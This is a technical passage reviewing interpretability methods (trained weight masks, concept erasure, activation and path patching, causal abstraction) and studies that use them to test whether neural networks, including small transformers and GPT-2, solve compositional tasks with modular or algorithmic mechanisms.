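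If removing a component hurts performance on new combinations more than on the comparison task, the network relies on that component more for new combinations, but this doesn't show what the component computes. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, therefore followed their ablations with precise edits to activations that changed a small transformer's behaviour in predictable ways.

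A clear double dissociation in Liu's trained models would show that they rely on particular layers to handle new combinations, but it would not support claims about how that reliance formed or about differences between models.

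## Finding subnetworks that do one part of the task

Ablation studies usually remove heads, layers or neurons because those are the units that make up a transformer. A subroutine doesn't have to follow these boundaries. It might use a few hundred weights in one head, half of an MLP and scattered weights in later layers, so no list of heads would capture it. Researchers can instead train a mask that keeps the weights needed for one subroutine and sets all others to zero. They then test the resulting subnetwork and the rest of the network separately.

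### Training a mask over frozen weights

The researcher starts with a network that already performs the whole task and freezes its weights. Each weight w_i then gets a mask value m_i, which is 1 if the weight stays and 0 if it goes. A second round of training adjusts only the mask, using examples that isolate the subroutine, such as the addition problems from a set that mixes addition and multiplication. In its basic form, this training minimizes

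L(w ⊙ m) + λ Σ_i m_i

Here w ⊙ m is the list of weights, each multiplied by its mask value, L is the subnetwork's error on the chosen examples, and λ is the penalty for each weight kept. Without the penalty, the mask could keep the entire network.

Gradient descent needs quantities that vary smoothly, but a mask value is either 0 or 1. One solution gives each weight a score s_i and sets its mask value to m_i = σ(βs_i), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). β increases during training, which pushes the mask values toward 0 or 1. For example, a score of 0.05 gives a mask value of 0.51 when β is 1 and 0.99995 when β is 200. Another solution draws each mask value at random and trains the probability of keeping the weight. The final mask has to be binary, because intermediate values would rescale the weights and could make the network compute something else.

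Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, introduced trained masks to find modules by their function. They set the penalty by training a mask on the full task, raising the penalty until accuracy starts to fall, and then lowering it slightly. If the penalty is too weak, the mask keeps weights the subroutine doesn't need, and separate modules can appear to overlap. If it is too strong, the mask discards essential weights.

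Swapping the mask's zeros and ones gives the inverted mask, which removes the subnetwork and keeps everything else. This is an ablation whose target was found by optimization. If the subnetwork is a module, the inverted mask should destroy its subroutine and leave the others intact. Removing weights that two subroutines share damages both, which makes the subnetwork look less modular.

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) builds the removal test into the search by adding a loss term that pushes the leftover network towards random guessing. This should produce more complete subnetworks. But because the search optimises for the leftover network to fail at the subroutine, that failure is no longer independent evidence. The leftover network's accuracy on *other* subroutines remains informative.

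### Addition, multiplication and SCAN

Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that specifies the operation. They then trained one mask on addition and another on multiplication. These are the results for an ordinary feedforward network:

| Weights kept | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Addition mask | 100% | 0% |
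| All except the addition mask | 13% | 69% |
| Multiplication mask | 1% | 100% |
| All except the multiplication mask | 20% | 17% |

The network looks perfectly modular when each subnetwork is tested alone. With the addition mask in place, it adds the numbers even when the input specifies multiplication. It looks much less modular when either subnetwork's weights are removed. It keeps some of its ability to multiply without the addition weights, but mostly fails at addition without the multiplication weights. There are 3.8 times as many multiplication weights as addition weights, and they evidently include many that addition needs. A recurrent network got at most 6% on either operation after either removal.

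A second experiment tested whether networks reuse weights. The networks had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. The same weights could have done both additions, but a recurrent network learned addition twice. With the weights for the first sum removed, it scored 2% on that sum and 100% on the second. To check that their method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues edited a feedforward network so that its hidden layers received both pairs of numbers in the same form. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely.

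They also applied the method to SCAN, the benchmark of commands such as *jump twice*. They trained a recurrent network and a transformer on a random sample of all kinds of command, so both learned to use *jump* in combinations. They then trained a mask on a set in which *jump* occurred only by itself. The other commands in that set still required every rule, so if the networks applied general rules, the mask should have kept the weights needed for *jump twice*. But accuracy on combinations with *jump* dropped sharply. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the final-layer weights that produce JUMP.

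Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had weights for particular combinations and hadn't learned a general solution. I would not go quite that far on this evidence alone, because the penalty removes every weight that the mask's training examples can do without. If a network has several weights supporting JUMP and a few are enough for the command on its own, the penalty will remove the rest, even if they belong to a general rule that needs them in longer commands.

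### The odd one out

Lepori and colleagues used masks to study subroutines within a single task. Their networks receive four images, each containing two shapes, and must pick the one that breaks a rule. In one version, the rule is that one shape must be both inside the other and touching it. A network could check the two conditions separately and combine the results, or learn a template for the whole arrangement.

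After training a network on the full rule, they trained a mask on a version where only "inside" matters. They then tested the subnetwork on two sets of problems. In both, three images satisfy the full rule, but the odd one out fails only on "inside" in one set and only on "touching" in the other. If the network checks the conditions separately, two differences should appear:

- the "inside" subnetwork should score higher on the "inside" problems than on the "touching" problems
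- the network without that subnetwork should score higher on the "touching" problems

A network that had learned only a template should show neither difference.

Other image tasks involved the number of shapes. In the language tasks, the odd sentence out broke agreement between a subject and its verb, or between a pronoun such as *himself* and the noun it refers to. The subroutines identified whether each of these two words was singular or plural. The vision transformers never learned the image tasks well enough, so the image results come from convolutional networks and the evidence about transformers comes from BERT-Small, a four-layer language model.

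The subnetwork difference was significant in all 16 combinations of architecture, task and subroutine. The removal difference was significant in eight of them, including three of the four for BERT-Small. Whether a subroutine was separable varied even within one task. For example, when the rule combined touching with the number of shapes, one type of convolutional network seemed to have a removable part for "touching" but handled number more diffusely.

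Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks with random weights for ten of the combinations. These networks also yielded subnetworks that did one subroutine better than the other. The subnetwork difference distinguished trained from random networks in only three of the ten cases, all of them in BERT-Small. A selective subnetwork is therefore poor evidence of a module, although three networks per condition are too few to show that trained and random networks are equivalent. The removal difference distinguished them in seven cases, so it provides most of the evidence for modules.

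Even the removal results, with eight successes out of 16, probably overstate how often modules occur in the trained networks. For each trained network and subroutine, Lepori and colleagues searched 24 combinations of settings and kept the one with the largest removal difference on validation examples. They reused those settings for the random networks without a separate search. This is a reasonable way to look for a modular subnetwork, but it favors the trained networks in the comparison. The study also leaves open how such modules relate to compositional generalization, because it did not test the networks on unseen combinations.

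### Circuits for ten string operations

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied a larger set of related subroutines. They trained a transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers on ten string operations and their combinations. *Copy* returns a string unchanged, *echo* doubles its last symbol, and *repeat* writes the string twice. *Reverse* puts the symbols in reverse order, *swap* exchanges the first and last symbols, and *shift* moves the first symbol to the end. The other four operations join two strings or discard one of them.

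Mondorf and colleagues masked individual activations rather than weights, and replaced the removed activations with an average. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) had made a similar change to an earlier masking method, arguing that zeros are better suited to compressing networks than to studying their mechanisms. Mondorf and colleagues also trained each mask to reproduce the full model's output probabilities, whether or not the model was right, which should make the masked model less likely to outperform the full one. They checked the method on small transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered all the neurons in those circuits.

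Each circuit closely matched the full model on its own operation, scoring from 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical output probabilities. The circuits for *echo*, *repeat* and *swap* could also copy, but the *copy* circuit couldn't perform those three operations. On *swap*, it scored 0.64 over all output positions but only 0.01 at the positions where swapping and copying give different symbols.

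The overlap between two circuits is the number of activations they share, divided by the number that belong to either. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30, while *reverse*, *swap* and *shift* scored between 0.36 and 0.42 with one another. Some overlap would occur by chance. For example, the *copy* and *repeat* circuits keep about 13% and 20% of the activations, and random sets of those sizes would score about 0.09. A stricter baseline would use random sets that match each circuit's number of activations in each part of the network, since the simpler circuits all rely heavily on the decoder's attention to the input. Despite their higher overlap, the *reverse*, *swap* and *shift* circuits did poorly on one another's operations.

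Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to at least one of them.

| Combined circuits | Operation tested | Better circuit alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Repeat* and *reverse* | *Echo* | 6% | 78% |
| *Swap* and *repeat* | *Reverse* | 27% | 56% |
| *Swap* and *repeat* | *Repeat* | 86% | 0% |
| *Reverse* and *echo* | *Echo* | 93% | 6% |

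The first result isn't composition in the usual sense, because *echo* doubles only the last symbol, which no sequence of repeating and reversing can do. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit shifts the activations towards a region where the model can perform *echo*. A simpler possibility is that adding any activations brings the circuit closer to the full model, which performs *echo* almost perfectly. Combining the *repeat* circuit with a random set of activations of the same size as the second circuit would test this.

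That explanation doesn't account for the losses in the last two rows, which may come from the replacement values. The missing parts of a combined circuit are replaced with averages from the first circuit's operation, which can still carry that operation's instruction. The same problem affects the tests of single circuits on other operations. When Mondorf and colleagues used zeros instead, several of the patterns for the six single-string operations disappeared.

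Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) report a more successful recombination in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. Their networks learned a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). To find the weights for each rule, they measured how much removing each weight changed that rule's output, so they didn't have to train a mask. Keeping only those weights largely preserved the rule and harmed the others, both in feedforward networks and in a small transformer. They could also connect the extracted parts along different pathways to compute a(a + b) without retraining, though this was not a new combination because the networks had already learned that rule.

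### A subnetwork that outperforms the whole model

In these studies, the full network could already do what the subnetwork did, but Kumon and Yanaka used masks to look for an ability that the full network mostly failed to show. They trained small transformers, with three encoder and three decoder layers, to translate English into Japanese or to turn English sentences into logical formulas (semantic parsing). In the training sentences, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in *The child gave the pen on the table to Liam*. The new sentences had them modifying indirect objects (*The friend gave the girl in the room a hat*) or subjects (*The friend in the room broke a cup*).

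For each pattern, they split 30,000 new sentences into two parts, trained a mask on one and tested the subnetwork on the other. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Task | Phrase modifies | Whole model | Subnetwork | Subnetwork on familiar structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% | 99.8% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% | 96.5% |
| Semantic parsing | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% | 94.3% |
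| Semantic parsing | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% | 98.3% |

Zeroing weights can improve accuracy if the network contains a good method and a bad one that overrides it. Suppose the good method adds 2 points to the score of the right answer, and the bad one adds 3 points to the score of a wrong answer. The whole model gets the sentence wrong, but it gets it right once the mask removes the bad method. If this explanation is right, the trained translator already contained a method that worked for 91.4% of the sentences with modified indirect objects.

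### Erasing syntax from the subnetwork

A high score doesn't show that a subnetwork works compositionally, because it could have used shortcuts, as a model can in some behavioural tests. Kumon and Yanaka therefore removed syntactic information from the model and its subnetworks and measured how much performance fell. If a subnetwork handles *the girl in the room* by working out the sentence's structure, it should fail without that information.

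Kumon and Yanaka used concept erasure, which removes a chosen kind of information from the activations while otherwise changing them as little as possible. After erasure with their chosen method, LEACE, no linear classifier (one that relies on a weighted sum of the activations) can predict the concept better than by always giving the same answer. For a yes-or-no concept, this means giving both classes the same average activation. For example, if tokens that begin a phrase average 3 along some direction and other tokens average 1, the two averages are equal after erasure. They applied LEACE to each layer in turn and passed the altered activations to the next, so that later layers couldn't easily recover the concept from earlier ones.

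Kumon and Yanaka erased two concepts, constituency (where phrases begin and end) and dependency (how words relate grammatically). Erasing all information about either one reduced the accuracy of the indirect-object subnetworks almost to zero, except that the translator kept some accuracy without dependency. So the subnetworks rely on syntax. But erasing only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects, which this pattern requires, lowered accuracy much less. They conclude that the subnetwork also has a non-compositional way of handling these sentences.

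For the subject pattern, by contrast, erasing constituency for modified subjects reduced accuracy almost as much as erasing all constituency, so the subnetwork's correct answers seemed to depend on the relevant structure. Erasing constituency for direct objects improved accuracy considerably, especially in semantic parsing. This fits the idea that the model had wrongly learned to associate modified phrases with direct objects, since it had seen them only there.

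Kumon and Yanaka checked the erasure in two ways. They first tested whether it had removed enough by training linear probes to recover the erased labels from the encoder's last layer. In almost every condition, the probes labelled all the words correctly in 0% of sentences, and the highest figure was 9.7%. This test is lenient on the erasure, because a single wrong label makes the whole sentence count as incorrect. A probe that labelled 60% of words correctly, with independent errors, would get a ten-word sentence entirely right only about 0.6% of the time.

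The second check tested whether the erasure had removed too much. Translating content words one at a time needs no syntax, so the erasure should leave this ability intact. A probe on the whole model translated every content word correctly in 90.1% of sentences before erasure, 88.8% after erasing constituency and 90.0% after erasing dependency. For the indirect-object subnetwork, the figures were 87.9%, 83.8% and 89.3%. General damage therefore explains little of the near-total failure after erasing all constituency.

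The weaker point is that LEACE can miss information in a non-linear form, which a linear probe can't detect. Kumon and Yanaka argue that this hardly matters, because erasing all linearly available syntax is usually enough to make the models fail. That shows the models need the linear part, but it doesn't rule out a non-linear trace of the one narrow concept whose erasure left much of the accuracy intact. If such a trace remains, the remaining accuracy could come from syntax. A partly non-compositional solution is therefore a plausible reading of the results, but not the only one.

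### Whether the mask creates the ability

A more basic objection is that the subnetwork's 91.4% does not measure compositional generalization in the same sense as the model's 47.0%. The translator's training data contained no modified indirect objects, but Kumon and Yanaka trained the mask on thousands of them, separate from the test sentences. The mask may therefore have learned part of the solution from those examples.

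Training a mask can teach a network a task without changing its weights. *SCoPE* (2026) describes a system that performs a series of tasks with fixed, random weights by training a different mask for each one, so all the task-specific learning is in the choice of connections. Lepori and colleagues' random networks are a smaller-scale example.

Kumon and Yanaka reply that their method has low complexity, meaning that the mask learns little of the task. They rely on *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, in which Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) trained masks and a small output layer on the language model BERT. The masks scored 86.9 on identifying grammatical dependencies in the trained model, but 54.3 after Cao and colleagues randomized everything except the word embeddings. The gap was much smaller for labelling parts of speech, at 93.4 against 87.5. How much a mask can learn thus depends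 heavily on the task, so the result for dependencies may not carry over to translation.

The size of the mask also matters. Cao and colleagues' main results use one mask value per neuron, or about 55,000 for BERT, while one per weight would take about 42 million. Kumon and Yanaka cite these results but mask individual weights, which gives the optimizer far more freedom.

Csordás and colleagues have a stronger defence of their masks. They trained them only on subsets of the data that the network had already learned, so a mask that introduced a new method would have improved accuracy little. They also masked only the early or only the late layers of several networks. If masking had changed the computation, the masked and unmasked layers should no longer have worked together, but accuracy usually fell only slightly. Kumon and Yanaka can't use the first argument, since their masks had to work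 on sentences that the model often got wrong.

Some of Kumon and Yanaka's results do suggest that the ability existed before they trained the masks. The same procedure reached only 12.4% on modified subjects in semantic parsing, so the masks couldn't produce just any behaviour. The translator's subnetwork also kept 99.8% accuracy on familiar structures. When they trained masks at different points in the translator's training, later subnetworks generalized better, although the whole model hardly improved. The subnetwork accuracy that remained after erasure was mostly stable from 200 epochs (passes through the training data) onward, which suggests that the non-compositional method came first and the syntactic one developed gradually. But mask training would also work better on a better-trained network, so the improvement does not show where the ability came from.

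### Controls that could separate the two

One control is to train the same kind of mask on a network with random weights, using a full search over settings. If that mask also reached 91%, the original result would be almost no evidence about the trained model. A low score would be less decisive, because the mask would have to learn the whole translation task from scratch. A stricter control is to train the mask on a translator that has seen the same kinds of sentence but no prepositional phrases. This translator could already handle the vocabulary and basic grammar, so if the mask still reached 91%, it must have supplied the ability to translate prepositional phrases.

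Another control replaces the correct translations with ones that follow a consistent false rule, such as translating *the girl in the room* as if it were *the room in the girl*. There is no reason to expect the translator to contain this rule. If a mask learned it as easily as the real one, success on the real one would not be evidence of an existing ability. Shuffling the translations at random would be less useful. No rule would connect the training sentences to the test sentences, so the control would show only whether a mask can memorize.

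Researchers can also exclude the tested pattern from the data used to train the mask. The strictest version trains the mask only on the model's original training data, as Csordás and colleagues did. Any rise above 47.0% would then have to come from the trained weights and the pressure to use fewer of them. Finding no rise would mean little, because training on those data does not favour a method that generalises over one that doesn't when both work on the data. A compromise is to train the mask on modified indirect objects and test it on modified subjects. Success would suggest a general rule for modified nouns, though only the comparison networks could show whether the model had that rule before the mask was trained.

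Kumon and Yanaka report none of these controls. Even if all of them supported the view that the ability already existed in the model, they would not show that the model uses it, because the whole translator still gets more than half of the sentences wrong. Inverting the mask would help little, because the subnetworks keep more than half of the weights in most layers, and removing that many would probably stop the model from translating anything.

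One of their experiments avoids the problem by not using a mask. They added training sentences in which a relative clause, such as *who lives nearby*, modifies a direct or indirect object. This gave the model a hint that indirect objects can take modifiers, without showing it a prepositional phrase in that position. The whole model's accuracy on the unseen pattern rose by about 40% in both tasks. When they erased the syntactic information about modified indirect objects, accuracy fell to just above its level without the hint, so most of the gain depended on that information. This is better evidence of a syntactic solution than the 91.4%, because the whole model produced the behaviour without having seen the pattern.

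## Swapping activations between inputs

Ablations and masks remove parts of a network, so they mostly show which answers the network still gives without those parts. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the same network produced on a different input. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, the researcher knows what information the replacement changes and can predict what the network should now answer.

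### Three runs and one number

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes patching as three runs. For example, a researcher could patch a network trained on SCAN-style commands using *jump twice* and *walk twice*, which differ only in the action. In the clean run, the network processes *jump twice* while the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes *walk twice*. In the patched run, it processes *walk twice* again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored one and lets the later layers compute as usual. Repeating the patched run for every head or layer shows where the network carries information about the action.

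The usual measure is the logit difference, LD. A logit is the score a network gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. Here LD is the logit of JUMP minus the logit of WALK, and the size of the effect is

normalized effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch closes three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it restored the clean result.

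A late head's stored activation already includes whatever earlier components contributed to it in the clean run, so an effect of 0.75 does not mean that the head alone accounts for three quarters of the behaviour. For example, in a chain of three heads where each passes on the only copy of a message, every head has an effect of 1.

### Choosing the pair

Like mean ablation, patching can only reveal components that respond to what differs between the inputs. Patching between *jump twice* and *walk twice* will not reveal a head that passes on *twice*, because both inputs contain that word.

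| Clean and corrupted commands | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| *jump twice*, *walk twice* | The action |
| *jump twice*, *jump thrice* | The number of repetitions |
| *jump twice*, *walk thrice* | Both, without separating them |

A study of composition needs pairs of the first two kinds. Swapping the activations of a module for the action should transfer the action without changing the number of repetitions. The pairs should also include combinations absent from the training data.

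Zhang and Nanda show that patching results can depend heavily on the choice of input pair. They studied the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as *When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to* with *Mary*. Patching detected only one of the three main name-copying heads when they changed the second *John* to *Mary*, but almost every version of the method detected all three when they instead changed the two names in the first clause.

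Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings. This avoids the need for a matching sentence but can disrupt the network's normal processing. On clean sentences, the name-copying heads gave the right name 58% of their attention. Exchanging the names reversed the names' roles, whereas after noise the heads split their attention between the right name (26%) and the wrong one (21%). Restoring the heads that normally steer them had a normalized effect of 1.04 after an exchange of names and 0.49 after noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* also reports that the amount of noise affects which components appear to belong to a circuit. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in a similar token whenever one is available.

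### Choosing the measure

Measuring the effect of a patch by probability can hide components that make the correct answer less likely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the clean answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Using probability therefore missed one of two heads that were identified as harmful using the logit difference. Probability also exaggerates effects near a threshold. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

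Accuracy is an even cruder measure. In the *jump* example, a patch that raises LD from −2 to −0.1 has a normalized effect of 0.32, but accuracy doesn't change because the network still outputs WALK.

Both papers favour the logit difference, but it can make a patch that only damages the network look partly successful. If the damage leaves the two actions with equal logits, LD becomes 0 and the normalized effect is (0 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33, even though the patch has transferred no information about jumping. Researchers should therefore check the two logits separately, to see whether JUMP has become the network's output or the logit for WALK has only fallen.

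### Restoring an answer and breaking one

The procedure so far tests whether a clean activation can restore the clean answer in a corrupted run. The reverse test puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and checks whether the answer breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough for the task, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect. If the task needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

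Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the gap between the two directions a precise meaning. Let Y(i, j) be the logit difference when the network runs on input i but the component's activation comes from input j, with c for clean and k for corrupted. Then

restoring effect = Y(k, c) − Y(k, k)

breaking effect = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k)

interaction = breaking effect − restoring effect

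In the *jump* example, the restoring effect is 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5. Suppose the reverse patch lowers the clean LD only from 4 to 3. The breaking effect is then 1 and the interaction is −3.5, which suggests that other components supply much of the same information in the clean run.

One such head in GPT-2 small is L9 H9, a name-copying head. Its restoring effect is 2.58, the largest of any head, but its breaking effect is only 0.29, which ranks twelfth. Nine heads that help the network detect a repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine are among the top 26 heads by breaking effect, but only one is among the top 26 by restoring effect. Their output is of little use unless the later heads that rely on it are also running on the clean sentence.

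Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the two inputs produce similar activations, and zero when the later layers respond linearly. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 for sentence pairs that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For name sentences, the correlation was 0.92 when the two names were swapped and 0.51 when all the names were new. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with new names was 0.15.

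Symmetry could explain part of this pattern. When either sentence in a pair can serve as the clean one, the restoring effect in one order equals the breaking effect in the other. If a dataset contains both orders equally often, the interactions cancel, so the average restoring and breaking effects agree however large the individual interactions are. Reporting the interaction for each pair would show how much of the agreement comes from this cancellation. Distance also seems to matter, since the interaction grew steadily as Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved a head's activation from its clean value to its corrupted one.

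Using only very similar pairs can leave out the relevant difference. Ranked by breaking effect, L5 H5 came second when the names were new but would fall outside the top 26 when the names were exchanged. Exchanging the names leaves one name repeated in both sentences, so the pair barely tests whether a component detects repetition. It is safer to patch in both directions, with more than one kind of pair, and to treat a large gap between the results as a sign that a component's importance depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

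### Patching a single path

Patching a head affects every later component that reads from it. Suppose head A influences the answer and head B reads from A. A may act only through B, or it may act directly while B amplifies the result. Patching A looks the same in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by letting the replacement activation reach only one chosen destination. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to study GPT-2 small's name circuit.

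Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add to the residual stream, the output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. Giving each occurrence of the input its own label turns this into

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Patching f₀ as a component changes both x₁ and x₃. Changing only x₃ tests the path that runs from f₀ through f₁.

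This precision can expose gaps in an accepted explanation. In the simplest account, induction heads continue repeated patterns by combining the current token, the token to be copied and a record of what came before that token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues restricted two induction heads in a small transformer to the information paths in this account. The account explained 28% of the heads' effect on prediction error, where 0% is as inaccurate as assuming that the heads do not matter. Adding paths that reach the same tokens through other first-layer heads raised this to 49%. These figures are for the web text they used and could differ on another dataset.

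### Why a predicted answer is stronger evidence than damage

If a researcher uses an account of a component to predict a specific wrong answer, and the network gives that answer, general damage to the network is a very unlikely explanation because it could have produced many other wrong answers. For example, when the right answer is a sequence of three colours and six colours are available, there are 215 wrong answers of the same length. The prediction also depends on what information the component carries, so the result is evidence about the component's function as well as about whether the network uses it.

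A patch can still produce the right answer through one of the normally inactive pathways that Grant and colleagues warn about. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this in four language models of up to seven billion parameters by forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges. When they patched the whole activation at one position, none of the successes depended on neurons outside those ranges. However, when they planted hidden pathways that relied on unusual combinations of individually normal values, this check caught at most 2.6% of the resulting false successes. The risk of false successes is greater for interventions trained to produce the expected answer.

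### A transformer that composes invented functions

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, combine path patching with a predicted change of answer to explain how a small transformer handles new combinations. The paper appeared in *PLOS One* in February 2026 and expands their 2025 preprint. Every prompt contains a question, some colour words and some invented functions. In simplified form:

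- Question: A S B
- Colours: A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- Function: B S D = pink blue pink

The network must infer what S does from the example. B is blue and D is pink, so S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again. The answer to A S B is therefore *blue red blue*. The definitions change from prompt to prompt, so memorizing one meaning for S would not help.

The network has a two-layer encoder, which reads the prompt, and a two-layer decoder, which produces the answer. After training on 10,000 prompts, it answered 94% of 2,000 new ones correctly. No test prompt repeated a whole set of definitions from training, although individual definitions could recur. Two arguments can form only 60 outputs of two to five colours, so training almost certainly included every pattern. The test prompts were new in how they combined symbols, colours and patterns.

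Tang and colleagues propose that the network follows a three-step algorithm:

1. *Unbind*: turn the function's example into a list of positions. *Pink* comes from D, the third symbol in B S D, and *blue* comes from B, the first, so the list is third, first, third.
2. *Rebind*: give each colour the position of its symbol in the question. In A S B, *red* is first and *blue* is third.
3. *Produce*: go through the list and output the colour at each position, which gives *blue red blue*.

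They assign these steps to six attention heads, numbering layers and heads from zero.

| Step | Head | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Unbind | Encoder L1 H0 | Links each colour in the function's output to its argument symbol |
| Unbind | Encoder L1 H2 | Links the same colours to the function symbol |
| Rebind | Encoder L0 H5 | Copies a symbol's position in the question to where the symbol appears in the definitions |
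| Rebind | Encoder L1 H1 | Passes that position from the symbol to its colour |
| Produce | Decoder L0 H6 | Reads along the function's output to find the next position needed |
| Produce | Decoder L1 H5 | Finds the colour with that position and outputs it |

An attention head attends to positions whose keys match its query, which is computed at the position that is attending. In the last head, decoder L1 H5, the query encodes the position that the function calls for, and the keys encode the colours' positions in the question.

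### Tracing the heads backwards

Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Decoder L1 H5 contributed most to the logits of the correct colours, and for the first three tokens of an answer it attended most strongly to the correct colour more than 90% of the time. To find the source of its keys, they held its queries at their normal values, replaced the direct contributions of all but one of the encoder heads with averages, and measured how often L1 H5 still attended to the correct colour. This identified encoder L1 H1, and repeating the procedure one step further back identified encoder L0 H5.

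On the query side, Tang and colleagues traced the signal to decoder L0 H6, but keeping a single encoder head did not work there. The network apparently establishes that D is third in B S D by comparing D's place in the prompt with S's, and it needs a different head to fetch each place. The researchers therefore removed one head at a time, which identified encoder L1 H0 and L1 H2. This method misses heads that have duplicates, whereas keeping a single head misses those that are useful only together.

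They also checked what information this route carries. The outputs of encoder L0 H5 clustered by a symbol's position in the question, and the same clusters appeared in L1 H1 and in the final head's keys. Ablating L0 H5 together with a similar head destroyed the clusters in L1 H1. Linear probes identified the function from the network's activations no better than chance. This fits an algorithm that reads each function's pattern from the prompt and stores no separate representation of the function.

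### Swapping the positions

Unlike these experiments, which removed information, the decisive test changed it. Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of the question's two arguments in the values that encoder L0 H5 passes on, while holding the final head's queries fixed. The values became those that the head would have read from the question B S A. If the proposed algorithm is correct, *red* should now count as third and *blue* as first, and the answer should change from *blue red blue* to *red blue red*.

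The final head's attention moved from the originally correct colour to the one the algorithm predicted. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%, and on average the logits of the original colours fell while those of the predicted colours rose. Randomly shuffling the position information produced no such systematic shift in attention or logits, so disturbing the positions is not enough to explain the result.

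The evidence about attention is much stronger than the evidence about answers. If the swap had fully controlled the output, the network would have answered the reversed question, and accuracy on questions with two different arguments should have fallen almost to zero, but most answers stayed correct. Tang and colleagues also report average logits instead of how often the network gave the whole predicted answer, so the 18-point drop could include some ordinary errors.

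They attribute the partial switch to redundancy. Two other decoder heads write colours to the output, and removing any single head in the network did little harm. A natural follow-up would swap the positions in all the heads that broadcast them and count how many answers match the prediction exactly.

Moving the function symbol to the front, from A S B to S A B, reduced performance to chance. This shows that the network's ability to compose functions is tied to one format. The result does not contradict the proposed algorithm, because the function had always come second in training.

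Tang and colleagues then trained a second network with three encoder and three decoder layers, four heads per layer, functions of up to five arguments and answers of up to 16 tokens. It scored 96.0%, and the algorithm recurred, with heads for all the same roles. However, one head performed the roles of both encoder L1 H0 (*unbind*) and L1 H1 (*rebind*), so the steps were not fully separated into different heads. They report the position swap only for the original network.

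The swap most strongly supports the claim that decoder L1 H5 functions by matching positions to select a colour. It also supports the claim that the network uses this mechanism, because changing the position information changed some of its answers, though other routes evidently contribute. Like ablation in a trained network, the swap does not test claims about how the mechanism forms or about differences between models.

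## Testing a proposed algorithm against the network

Tang and colleagues' position swap tested one step of a three-step algorithm. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing every step in this way and scoring the result. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. If the algorithm is right, changing a part of the network should affect the network's answer in the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm's answer.

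### Variables, arrows and swaps

Adding 1 to a binary number makes a simple example. A digit flips if every digit to its right is 1, so 1011 becomes 1100. For each position, the algorithm needs three variables:

- B is the input digit.
- C is the carry, which is 1 if all the digits to the right are 1.
- Y is the output digit, which is 1 if exactly one of B and C is 1.

Arrows show which variables determine which others. Here they run from the input to B and C, and from B and C to Y.

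An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is 1011 and the source is 1010. At the second digit from the left, the base has B = 0 and a carry of C = 1, so Y is 1. The source has C = 0, and setting the base's carry to that value changes Y to 0. To test whether the network behaves the same way, the researcher runs it on 1011, replaces the activation of the part matched to C with its activation from 1010, and checks whether the second output digit becomes 0. This is activation patching in which the algorithm determines the correct result in advance.

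Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer:

IIA(V) = (pairs where the network's answer after swapping V's part equals the algorithm's answer after changing V) / (all pairs tested)

The choice of pairs affects the score. If the base and source have the same carry, the algorithm predicts no change, so swapping an irrelevant component would pass the test. If half of the pairs are like this, such a component can score 50%. A safer test uses only pairs for which the algorithm's prediction differs from the network's normal answer.

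### Learning where a variable is

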